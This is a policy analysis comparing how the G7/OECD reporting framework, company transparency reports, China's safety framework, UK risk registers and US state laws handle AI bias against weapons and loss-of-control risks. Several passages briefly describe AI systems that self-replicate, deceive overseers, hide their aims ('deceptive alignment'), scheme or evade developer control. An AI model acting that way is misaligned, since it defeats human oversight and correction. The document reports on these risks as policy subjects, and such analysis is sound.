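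The fourth entry comes closest to loss of control, since a model that had copied itself onto other computers would be harder to shut down. But the G7 did not mention models that deceive people or resist oversight, though President Biden did in the executive order he signed the same day the G7 published its code.

Under later actions in the G7 code, developers should also discuss bias in their public reports, prioritize research on avoiding it, and manage their training data to reduce it. The code mentions CBRN only once. As with NIST's 212 actions, the number of mentions doesn't show which risk worried the drafters more.

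The G7 also says organizations should not develop or deploy systems that are "not acceptable", including those that are "particularly harmful to individuals or communities" or pose "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". Like NIST's advice on when to stop, this could cover severe discrimination as well as weapons, but the G7 gives no test for either.

The vagueness is understandable because the code needed agreement from both the EU, which was close to adopting a binding law in late 2023, and the United States, which relied mostly on voluntary commitments. The G7 said that different jurisdictions "may take their own unique approaches" to the actions. A required bias test or weapons threshold would have been much harder to reconcile with that flexibility.

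### The questions companies answer

The G7 promised to develop ways of monitoring whether companies followed the code. It gave the job to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that works on economic policy. The OECD tested a questionnaire in the summer of 2024 and launched it in February 2025, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections. Companies took part voluntarily, and the OECD published their answers.

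The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* includes three questions that mention bias and none that mention CBRN, self-replication or loss of control. Question 2d is about how an organization promotes data quality and reduces "risks of harmful bias". The other two are about published evaluations and research spending. The cybersecurity questions cover how a company protects its own systems, not whether its model could attack someone else's.

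A company could therefore complete the form without mentioning weapons. The most natural place to mention them is question 1a, on how the organization defines and classifies risks, but the company chooses which risks to include. The OECD may have worded the question broadly because so many kinds of organization were eligible. Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea, for example, filed a report in April 2025, ten days before OpenAI did, and a question about pathogen design would have had little relevance to a school.

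The OECD does not check what organizations submit, and it warns readers that taking part does not certify compliance with the G7 code. The code names both bias and weapons as risks and expects developers to assess them, but nobody can make a developer do so, and a company that skips the form faces no penalty.

### What the first reports contained

Perset and Fialho Esposito's *How are AI developers managing risks?* analyzed the answers of 20 organizations for the OECD in September 2025. The OECD's summary, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, gives ten findings. Organizations with highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Larger technology firms tended to focus on systemic risks and had more advanced evaluation methods. Organizations were also spending money on research into bias detection, fairness and other topics, but the summary gives no amounts.

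Several participants reported that filling in the form had unexpectedly clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between technical, legal and executive staff. This modestly supports using a single document, because a company that must answer questions about bias, security and testing on one form has to get the people who work on them to talk to each other. However, these reports come only from organizations that volunteered, which were probably the most inclined to find the exercise useful.

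Bogen and colleagues reviewed 24 reports, 110 survey responses and a set of interviews. They found the reports, which ranged from nine to 60 pages, hard to compare. Some organizations wrote as developers and others as users of somebody else's model, and several marked multiple questions "not applicable". About a third of the reports relied heavily on links to other documents. The OECD launched the framework partly to help people compare companies, and on this evidence it did not do this well.

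Participants strongly objected to ranking the reports as a remedy. The OECD's summary records their concern that a ranking could penalize honesty. The concern has some merit. Suppose one company reports that its model serves Swahili speakers 15% worse than English speakers, and another writes only that it is committed to fairness. A careless ranking would mark down the company that ran the test. But a ranking could also reward companies for publishing results, good or bad. Without some standard of that kind, the second company has no reason to change its answer.

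### OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic compared

Three of the reports from April 2025 show how differently companies answered.

| | Harmful bias | Weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Compares performance across demographic groups, with no results or limits given | Capability levels that require safeguards | Tests for autonomy, and outside tests for scheming |
| Microsoft | Data requirements that teams "may be required" to meet | A tracked capability that can lead to a pause | Tracks "advanced autonomy" |
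| Anthropic | Refers readers to published results | No direct mention | No direct mention |

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) lists both bias and weapons among the risks that receive "particular attention". Bias there means unequal performance between groups of users, or harmful stereotypes. OpenAI treats the two risks differently. A model rated "High" for a dangerous capability needs sufficient safeguards before OpenAI can deploy it, and one rated "Critical" needs them before OpenAI can develop it further. The company writes that fairness evaluations can also inform deployment decisions, but it doesn't describe a level of unfairness that would delay deployment.

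OpenAI's answer to the bias question is even weaker. OpenAI says in general terms that it assesses bias and discrimination, then describes filters that remove sexual material, violence, hateful content and personal information from training data. Filtering out hateful content may reduce some stereotypes, but none of these filters would reveal whether a model ranks equally qualified applicants differently, and OpenAI notes that filtering alone cannot address "nuanced and context-specific harms". Elsewhere in the report, it links to a research paper on fairness in ChatGPT, which would have been a better answer.

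Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is the most detailed of the three on weapons. The company tracks whether a model gives "significant capability uplift" to someone trying to develop or use a CBRN weapon. Models it rates as high or critical risk get further review and safeguards before release. Microsoft commits to pausing development and deployment if it cannot reduce a risk enough. The same process covers "advanced autonomy", meaning a model's ability to complete expert-level tasks by itself, including AI research. This ability is relevant to loss of control but is not the same thing, because a highly autonomous model can still stop when told to.

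Microsoft's answer on bias is about data. Depending on the product, a team may have to check whether a dataset is large enough, suitable and inclusive. More usefully, Microsoft reports under another question that teams must notify its Office of Responsible AI about "sensitive uses", including those that affect people's "life opportunities". A hiring tool would surely qualify. Because this requirement depends on what a product is for, it can apply to a biased product before anyone has measured the bias. The report does not give the criteria the office applies after a team notifies it.

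Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) consists mostly of directions to the company's Transparency Hub, a section of its website. It refers readers to the hub for "bias evaluation results" and to another part of the hub for the classification of risks. The report itself states that Anthropic teaches all new staff about its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for catastrophic risks, but it does not contain the word "weapons".

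Anthropic's report is the shortest, but it is not necessarily the worst on bias. It links to test results, which can be more useful than three paragraphs about principles. But a company can change its website after filing, so a reader in 2026 may not see what Anthropic was reporting in 2025.

Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) has the same imbalance as OpenAI's and Microsoft's. It describes capability levels for misuse and for "deceptive alignment", in which a model hides its real aims from its overseers. It also describes an alert threshold that warns when a model may be approaching one of those levels. On bias, it cites Google's commitment to avoid "unfair bias" and mentions continuing research.

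The companies gave mostly general answers about bias, although the OECD asked about it by name. Three of the four gave thresholds for weapons risks, which the OECD had not asked about, most likely because they already had frameworks for catastrophic risks and copied from them. The answers on bias may also have been general because question 2d combines bias with data quality, which may have led companies to write about datasets. Four reports are too few to prove much, but they suggest that a question on a form will not produce a specific answer if the company has not already decided how to handle the risk.

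### The second version

The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 of the reporting framework on May 28, 2026. The new version covers AI agents and has separate questions for model developers, application developers and companies that use AI, which should help with the problem of the school and the pathogen. More than 50 organizations promised to report, including Mistral AI and Amazon.

The OECD's list shows 35 reports published in October and November 2026, compared with 25 in all of 2025. OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic each filed again, but no new report from Mistral AI or Amazon had appeared by November 19. Many of the new participants are small firms or French companies, including RATP, which runs the Paris metro. Participation has grown mostly among organizations that use AI or build products on it. Bias is a practical concern for these organizations, but few of them could create a weapons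 risk by themselves.

### Where China's framework places each risk

National Technical Committee 260, the Chinese standards body for cybersecurity, published version 1.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework in Chinese and English in September 2024. The committee presented it as a way to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping had announced in October 2023, so the document had a diplomatic purpose as well as a technical one.

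Version 1.0 divides risks into those inherent in the technology and those that arise from its use, and discrimination appears in both categories. Biased algorithms are an inherent risk, alongside poor explainability and weak robustness. Worsening social discrimination is a risk of use, listed under ethical risks with loss of control. The committee describes loss of control in stronger terms than the G7 or NIST did. It says an AI system might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to take power from people. The framework puts help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons in a different group of use risks, called real-world risks, together with ordinary crime.

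Few official documents group bias and loss of control so closely. The grouping makes some sense if "ethical" means anything that upsets the proper relationship between people and machines. It is less helpful for deciding what to do, because one team is unlikely to know how to fix both.

The committee matched each type of risk with technical and broader governance measures in a summary table. For weapons, developers should restrict functions that people could abuse and trace what customers use a system for. For the ethical group, they should filter training data and check outputs to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief, gender, age and several other characteristics. Systems in critical sectors should also have efficient emergency controls. These are the closest measure in the group to a remedy for loss of control but, like NIST's advice on deactivation, they depend on the system obeying.

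Version 2.0, from September 2025, adds a third category for indirect effects on society and moves the ethical risks into it. It also discusses weapons at greater length, including the concern that models that are trained on broad scientific material and can look up more could give extremists knowledge that existing controls were meant to keep from them. Preventing loss of control is now one of the framework's basic principles.

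The new version also grades risk on five levels, from low to extremely severe, based on how capable a system is and where and how widely people use it. Wide use of a biased hiring model therefore counts toward a higher grade, but might not be enough to make its bias a systemic risk under the EU's definition. Because the criteria are qualitative, two assessors could easily grade the same model differently.

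### From listed risks to required tests

China had a binding rule on AI discrimination before it published the framework. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require providers to take steps against discrimination when they design algorithms, choose training data and run a service. Providers whose publicly available services could influence opinion must also pass a security assessment and register.

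Committee 260 explained how to carry out that assessment in its *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, published in early 2024. It lists 31 risks, nine of which are kinds of discrimination. A provider must write at least 2,000 test questions, including at least 50 for each kind of discrimination. It then tests the model on at least 1,000 of them, drawn at random, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025. The standard is formally a recommendation, but regulators use these requirements when deciding whether a service can register, so a failing score can delay a release.

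That is a firmer threshold for bias than anything in NIST's profile, the EU code or the G7 reports. But a model can fail many of the discrimination questions and still pass, because the 90% applies to all the questions together. Suppose a provider writes 2,000 questions, with only the minimum of 450 on discrimination. A random draw of 1,000 would include about 225 on discrimination. The model could answer 100 of these (about 44%) unacceptably and still pass if its other answers were all acceptable.

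The test also checks for discriminatory *content*. It would catch a chatbot that insults people from a particular province but would probably miss one that ranks their job applications slightly lower, since each ranking could look reasonable on its own. The list that includes discrimination also covers political offenses, such as inciting people to subvert state power. Chinese regulators already had strong reasons to control what chatbots tell the public, and discrimination most likely got a numerical test because it could be checked the same way.

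Labeling moved more directly from the framework into law. Version 1.0 called for rules on marking AI-generated content, and regulators published a draft the same month. The final rules took effect in September 2025, along with a mandatory technical standard.

The 31 risks do not include loss of control or help with CBRN weapons, although a question about making a bomb could come under terrorism or national security. In April 2025, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google each described a threshold for dangerous capabilities but no limit for bias. China's registration test had a limit for bias but no such threshold. Its results are also harder for outsiders to examine, because regulators publish the names of registered services but not their assessments. The G7 volunteers' reports are public, so anyone can see what they leave out.

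## National risk registers and the ranking of chronic against catastrophic risks

NIST and the G7 left each company to decide which of the listed risks matters most. Governments rank other dangers with a risk register, a list of risks scored for likelihood and impact. The UK government has published one since 2008. It scores floods, pandemics and weapons attacks on the same scale, but it classes AI as a "chronic" risk, a continuing harm that builds up slowly, and analyzes it separately without a score.

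### How the UK scores an emergency

The public register is based on a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment. For each risk, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the event, excluding very unlikely extremes. According to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the pandemic scenario assumes that up to half the population falls ill.

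The department responsible for the risk then estimates how likely the scenario is to happen at least once in the next five years. For attacks it looks only two years ahead, because malicious threats change faster. It also estimates the impact on seven aspects of national life, including human welfare, essential services and the economy. Both estimates become scores from 1 to 5. The UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2023) gives these bands, with deaths and cost as examples of how it measures impact:

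| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The government plots the results on a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. A pandemic scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact.

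A scale like this has to compare lives with money. The government gives 201 to 1,000 deaths the same score as a loss of billions of pounds, which implies that one death is comparable to a loss of several million pounds. The scale makes that rate visible, so people can object to it.

The bands are least informative at the extremes. An attack that killed 1,001 people and one that killed a million would both score 5 for deaths. Yearly chances of one in 100,000 and one in ten million would both score 1 for likelihood.

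Like the UK, Canada scores scenarios for likelihood and impact, but it involves more people in the assessment. In the UK, the responsible department does the scoring and panels of experts challenge it. Public Safety Canada's *National Risk Profile Methodology* describes assessment sessions that include provinces, municipalities, Indigenous organizations, companies and charities. This lets some of the people a harm would affect argue about how serious it is, although Canada uses the sessions to gather evidence on disasters, not on biased decisions.

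### Where the UK put AI

In 2021, the UK's classified assessment covered about 130 chronic and acute risks, according to Computer Weekly. An acute risk is a discrete event that needs an emergency response, such as a fire or a terrorist attack. A chronic risk gradually erodes the economy, security or people's way of life.

Chronic risks are hard to score because many of them are already happening. Older guidance, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published as evidence, told officials to describe a chronic risk as an increase or decrease over a set period. Taken literally, that instruction would miss a steady harm, such as a biased benefits system that costs claimants the same amount every year.

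The government removed chronic risks from the register in 2023 to make it useful to emergency planners, since chronic risks usually call for policy changes instead. AI appeared only in a short passage on chronic risks, alongside climate change, drug-resistant infections and organized crime. The passage mentioned misinformation and lost economic competitiveness, but neither bias nor weapons.

The UK Government's *National Risk Register*, published in January 2025, listed AI as one of 26 chronic risks, but the government kept its analysis of them classified. In July it released a public version, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*. The AI entry covers biased training data that leads to unfair decisions and the possible use of advanced AI to design biological weapons, but does not mention loss of control.

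None of the 26 risks has a score. Officials argued that "traditional, probabilistic impact assessments" are less effective for lasting problems that affect whole systems. They reviewed research, held workshops on possible futures and mapped how the risks affect one another.

That map connects AI, through the design of biological weapons, to CBRN attacks, an acute risk with a place on the matrix. It also connects AI, through bias, to "disproportionate impacts on vulnerable persons", another chronic risk without a score. A department can therefore raise the score that emergency planners use if AI makes weapons attacks more likely, but it has no score to raise if AI makes discrimination worse.

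The 2026 register, published in July, strengthened the connection between chronic risks, including AI, and acute emergencies. Departments must now provide evidence of how chronic risks make these emergencies worse. The government also added seven risks, including interference in democracy and several cyber threats (Defence Online, 2026). The government noted that AI can make cyberattacks faster and easier to launch, but still classed AI itself as a chronic risk.

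In February 2026, the UK government was asked in Parliament whether its next national risk register would include loss of control. In the written answer, UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis replied that the science department has a separate AI risk register, which covers loss of control as well as risks to the economy and society. The UK therefore has a combined list of AI risks, but the government does not appear to have published it, so outsiders cannot see whether it ranks them.

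### A certain £20 million against an unlikely £50 billion

Imagine that a government uses AI to check benefit claims, and that the system wrongly refuses more people from one ethnic group. It costs them £20 million every year. The same government also faces a possible AI-related catastrophe that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year and would cost £50 billion. These numbers are invented. The expected loss from the catastrophe is:

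1/1,000 × £50 billion = £50 million a year.

By this measure the catastrophe is two and a half times as serious as the biased system.

Under the UK's bands, the two risks instead tie if their likelihood and impact scores are multiplied. The biased benefits system scores 5 for likelihood, because the loss is certain, and 2 for impact. The catastrophe has about a 0.5% chance of happening within five years, so it scores 2 for likelihood and 5 for impact, and both products are 10. Organizations often rank their risks this way, although the UK register only plots the two scores. In practice, the government would leave the benefits system off the matrix because its harm is chronic.

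The tie breaks if the catastrophe is an attack instead of an accident, because the government would then look only two years ahead. The chance over that period would be just below 0.2%, which scores 1, so the product would drop to 5 even though the yearly chance is the same.

| Method | Benefits system | Catastrophe | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss | £20 million | £50 million | Catastrophe |
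| Scores, with one year of benefit losses | 5 × 2 = 10 | 2 × 5 = 10 | Tie |
| Same scores, if the catastrophe is an attack | 5 × 2 = 10 | 1 × 5 = 5 | Benefits system |
| Scores over five years | 5 × 3 = 15 | 2 × 5 = 10 | Benefits system |
| Scores over 25 years | 5 × 3 = 15 | 3 × 5 = 15 | Tie |
| Expected yearly loss, with claimants' losses tripled | £60 million | £50 million | Benefits system |

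A longer time horizon raises the benefits system's score first and then the catastrophe's. Over five years, claimants lose £100 million, which raises the impact score to 3. Over 25 years, they lose £500 million, which still scores 3, while the chance of the catastrophe rises to about 2.5%, which raises its likelihood score to 3. By contrast, as long as neither risk changes, the catastrophe's expected loss is two and a half times the benefits system's over any period.

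The last row takes account of who loses the money. Losing £200 hurts someone on benefits more than it hurts an average taxpayer. If each pound that claimants lose counts as three, the biased system costs the equivalent of £60 million a year and ranks above the catastrophe. Any weight above 2.5 has this effect. But if a quarter of the catastrophe's cost also fell on claimants, the same weighting would raise its expected loss to £75 million and rank the catastrophe first again. The UK government collects descriptions of how each emergency would affect vulnerable people, but its published method doesn't include a numerical weight for them.

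The ranking also depends on the 1-in-1,000 estimate. If the probability were 1 in 2,500, the two expected losses would be equal. An auditor could check the £20 million by reviewing refused claims, but there is no similar way to check the probability.

### Cox's criticism of risk matrices

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox examined the mathematics of these grids in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%.

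Under the UK's scoring bands, a risk that scores 2 for likelihood and 5 for economic impact could have an expected loss of between £20 million (0.2% of £10 billion) and about £1 billion (1% of £100 billion). A risk that scores 5 for likelihood and 2 for impact could have an expected loss of between £2.5 million and £100 million. These ranges overlap, so the scores alone can't show which risk has the larger expected loss.

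In his most serious warning, Cox showed that a matrix can be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than choosing at random, when frequent risks tend to be mild and rare ones severe. A combined list of AI risks roughly fits this pattern, with biased decisions at one end and weapons attacks at the other. Not every matrix of AI risks would fail this badly, since the result depends on the risks and on where the bands begin and end. But Cox's finding is a good reason not to rank bias against weapons by multiplying two scores.

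He also pointed out that a matrix is a poor guide to spending, partly because it omits the cost of reducing each risk. Suppose the government could fix the benefits system for £5 million and save claimants £20 million a year. Extra security costing £100 million a year would cut the chance of the catastrophe by a tenth, reducing expected losses by £5 million a year. The government should then fix the benefits system first, even though the catastrophe is the larger risk, but a cheaper security measure might reverse that order.

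The UK's matrix is better than many. The government has published percentages where other organizations use words like "high" and "medium", and officials rate their confidence in each score. The government uses the matrix to plan for consequences that many emergencies share, such as mass casualties or power cuts, which is a more modest purpose than dividing up a budget. A hospital can prepare for those consequences without knowing the exact order of the risks.

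### The House of Lords inquiry

During the Covid-19 pandemic, a House of Lords committee studied the UK's risk planning, with AI as one of its case studies. Its report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning, 2021), found "a bias against low likelihood-high impact risks" and a failure to account for chronic ones. Chronic AI risks such as algorithmic bias and catastrophic ones such as loss of control would therefore both have fared badly. The committee also warned that scoring likelihood and impact could give officials false confidence in their priorities.

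The committee wanted a flexible target for spending on resilience and an independent office, led by a chief risk officer, to check the government's preparations. The Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022) accepted many of the committee's recommendations and rejected two. It promised to consider the proposed office further. It agreed with "the principle of investing in resilience" but did not adopt a spending target. It also defended the value of assessing attacks and accidents with "a single, consistent methodology".

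The 2023 register answered part of the criticism by assessing accidents and natural hazards over five years, and it moved chronic risks to a separate analysis. In the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), the government said that risks such as AI and climate change require "a different type of response". This is a fair point, since no emergency plan would fix a biased benefits system. But the public then had to wait almost two years for the separate analysis.

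The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank that works on extreme risks, argued that five years was still too short. It wanted a horizon of 15 to 25 years for risks that are both chronic and catastrophic, possibly in their own register. The UK's two categories fit such risks poorly. For instance, people could gradually lose control of AI as they hand over more decisions, without any single event that calls for an emergency response.

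### Whether a register entry changes preparation

The register did poorly in its best-known test, the COVID-19 pandemic, which showed that a country can rank a risk highly and still prepare for the wrong scenario. The government had ranked a pandemic among its highest-priority risks for a decade, but planners had expected influenza, and the Lords committee found the UK clearly unprepared. The official estimate for a new infectious disease, such as a coronavirus, was up to 100 deaths. Lord Arbuthnot, the committee's chair, told the House of Lords that about 211,000 people had died by January 2023.

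There is some evidence that preparation has improved since then. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a progress report, describes the country's largest-ever pandemic exercise and explains that officials use the classified assessment to plan for floods, attacks and other severe risks. The UK Government also reported in 2025 that it had renewed oversight arrangements for each catastrophic risk. But these changes followed a pandemic and a public inquiry, either of which could have prompted them without a register.

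The evidence on spending is weaker. Researchers do not seem to have published a comparison of budgets before and after a risk joined the UK register. The Lords committee found that the government was reluctant to pay for prevention, especially against unlikely disasters, even though prevention costs much less than response. When the government published the chronic analysis in July 2025, a minister compared resilience to insurance and told Parliament that "no one spends their whole income on it".

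A named department has to assess each acute risk, and the register describes what responders would need if it happened. The chronic analysis gives only examples of mitigations, which officials warn "may not represent current government policy".

### The AI Security Institute drops bias

The UK government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models. According to the announcement, its remit ranged from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the unlikely but extreme possibility of people losing control of AI completely.

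On February 14, 2025, the UK science department renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The department said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The United States renamed its own institute a few months later. The UK institute's work may have changed less than the new name suggested, since its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

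Specialization has advantages. Tests for weapons risks need people with security clearance and unusual scientific training, while the UK already has equality and data protection regulators that can investigate a biased benefits system after people complain. But the institute has been able to test some leading models before release, which would be a good time to look for bias that many later products could inherit.

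Five months after the renaming, the government published the chronic risks analysis, which again put bias and biological weapons in one entry. It gave three examples of how the UK was reducing the risks from AI: the AI Security Institute, a health service AI laboratory, and a research program on AI security. None of the three descriptions mentions bias.

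## US states that legislate on discrimination and frontier safety separately

Colorado, California and New York have written separate laws on harms that NIST and the G7 list together. Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, but its lawmakers delayed it and then voted to replace it with a weaker one before the state had enforced it. California and New York each passed a law in 2025 that covers only catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. California's has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

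### What Colorado required in 2024

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) applied to companies that developed or used AI to make, or help make, important decisions about people in the state, such as whether they got a job, a loan, a home or medical care. It defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavors people because of their race, sex, age, disability or another protected characteristic. Because the definition included impact, it could cover a hiring tool that no one intended to discriminate, and it set no minimum number of victims.

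Developers and the companies using their systems both had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable discrimination. A developer had to tell its customers how it had evaluated a system for discrimination. An employer that used the system had to run a risk management program, assess the system every year and tell applicants that it was using AI. Employers with fewer than 50 staff could skip the program and the assessments under some conditions.

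Unlike NIST's profile, the law required companies to assess bias. It did not specify how large a gap between groups would delay a release, but a developer that found a large gap and sold the tool anyway would have struggled to show reasonable care.

### How Colorado replaced its law

Governor Jared Polis signed the bill in May 2024 but urged lawmakers to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, the employment-law blog Workforce Bulletin reported. All nine sponsors were Democrats, according to LegiScan's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Technology companies objected that the law was too strict and would hold back innovation.

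Colorado lawmakers failed to agree on changes to the state's AI law in their regular 2025 session. That August, Governor Polis called them back, mainly to close a $750 million budget gap, and asked them to reconsider the AI law too (The Colorado Sun, 2025). They still could not agree on its substance, so they passed a bill titled "Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems" that moved the law's start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

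Elon Musk's xAI sued Colorado's attorney general in April 2026, arguing that the term "algorithmic discrimination" in the state's AI law was unconstitutionally vague, CFO Dive reported. The US Justice Department challenged a provision on diversity, presumably the exemption for companies that use AI to widen a pool of applicants "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". On April 27 a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of the law (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*).

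Polis signed the replacement on May 14. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) keeps most of the duties to inform people and drops most of the duties to prevent discrimination:

| | 2024 law | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Required | Dropped |
| Developer's account of its bias testing | Required | Dropped, but it must disclose known risks |
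| Risk management program and yearly assessment | Required | Dropped |
| Notice that a company is using AI | Required | Required |
| Explanation after a rejection | Required | Required within 30 days |
| Human review of a rejection | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Telling the attorney general about discovered discrimination | Within 90 days | Dropped |

Colorado's existing ban on discrimination still applies, and the new law strengthens it in one respect. A developer can now share liability when an employer uses its tool as intended and the result is illegal discrimination. The new law also voids contracts that shift a company's own share of the blame to someone else. These changes give a rejected applicant a clearer claim against the company that built the tool. But the applicant has to discover the discrimination and prove it, and companies no longer have to produce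 the assessments that would have served as evidence.

The privacy group EPIC complained that lawmakers had removed many important safety and testing requirements. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both bills, was less concerned. He told CBS News that his first law had been "pretty aggressive" and that he was "maybe a little bit ahead of" his time.

Lawmakers gave the attorney general's department $46,190 to implement the new law in its first budget year, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. AI rules rarely include staffing figures in their text, and this figure is very low for a law that covers employers, banks, landlords and schools across a state.

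The replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027. The 2024 duties seem to have taken legal effect on June 30, since lawmakers did not repeal them earlier, but Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was still suspended in October. The attorney general has said he will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise is not binding, and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations.

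### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties fall only on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

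- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Discrimination cannot meet this definition, however many people it harms. A model that unfairly rejected 300,000 job applicants would do none of the three things on the list. Lawmakers also excluded information that people can find elsewhere in much the same form. This exclusion resembles NIST's comparison between a chatbot and a search engine.

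California requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The developer chooses its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so the state has not decided what should stop a release. But once a developer writes a threshold into its framework, the state can penalize it for ignoring the safeguards it promised. The developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

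With each new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state's emergency services office regular, non-public summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced the original text of New York's RAISE Act with California's definition of catastrophic risk and many of California's duties, sometimes word for word. New York requires faster reports of serious incidents than California does, and it created an office in its Department of Financial Services to receive them. That department already oversees insurers, including their use of AI that might discriminate, so one agency will deal with both discrimination and catastrophic risk, though under different rules.

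| | Colorado SB 24-205 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers and users of AI for important decisions | Developers of the largest models with revenue over $500 million | Same as California |
| Harm | Unlawful unequal treatment or impact | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Same as California |
| Deadline for reporting harm | 90 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
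| Who can sue | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $20,000 per violation | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Status in December 2026 | Not enforced; replacement starts January 1, 2027 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Starts January 1, 2027 |

California and New York also require a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

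Under Colorado's consumer protection law, which also applies to the 2026 replacement, each affected person can count as a separate violation. A company that illegally failed to notify 1,000 applicants could in theory owe $20 million, far more than the maximum penalty for one violation of California's SB 53. In practice, Colorado's attorney general must normally give the company 60 days to fix the problem first, and the state has added only 0.4 of a full-time position to look for violations.

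### California's rules on discrimination

California regulates AI discrimination too, but through its civil-rights and privacy rules. Civil Rights Council regulations that took effect in October 2025 apply the state's existing employment discrimination law to automated decisions. Employers must keep the relevant data for four years. If a rejected applicant sues, the court can consider whether the employer tested its system for bias, how good the tests were and how the employer responded to the results. The regulations do not require testing, but not having tested can count against an employer in court.

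California's privacy rules come into force on January 1, 2027, the same day as Colorado's new law. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes the two as having "vastly different thresholds". California's privacy rules apply when a system replaces, or substantially replaces, a human decision. Colorado's law requires only that the system's output affect the result and be more than a trivial factor. If a recruiter reads an AI ranking and then carefully makes up her own mind, Colorado's law could therefore apply when California's privacy rules do not, though the civil-rights regulations would still apply to her employer.

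### One company under both sets of rules

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue has trained a model large enough to come under SB 53. In February 2027 it releases a new version, along with a tool that uses the model to rank job applicants for employers in California and Colorado. Before the release, its biosecurity team finds that the model beats most specialists at troubleshooting virus experiments. Its fairness team finds that the hiring tool recommends 30% of applicants in one group and 21% in another.

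California requires the developer to publish a summary of the virus result, and from January 2027 New York does too. If the result crosses a threshold in its published framework, the developer must also apply the safeguards that framework requires. It can choose to delay the release, but it has to do so only if its framework requires a delay.

Neither frontier law requires the developer to mention the hiring result. The second group's selection rate is 70% of the first group's, below the four-fifths level that US employment regulators adopted in 1978 as a rough sign of discrimination. US law therefore has a numerical warning level for bias, but investigators use it to decide which employers to look at, and falling below it does not delay the sale of a tool.

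In Colorado, the developer must tell employers about the "known risks" of its tool, which would surely include this gap. A competitor that never tested its tool would have nothing to disclose. Colorado's 2024 law largely avoided this problem, because the competitor would have had to explain how it had evaluated its tool for discrimination. California's civil-rights regulations encourage testing, because an employer there may want to show a court that somebody tested the tool properly.

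The public and two state agencies learn about the virus experiments, while employers in Colorado learn about the hiring gap. No official receives both results, so nobody outside the company would notice if it spent almost everything on one problem and neglected the other. A combined framework would at least put both questions on one form, though the G7 reports showed that this might not be enough to fix the problem.

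### NIST's list in state law

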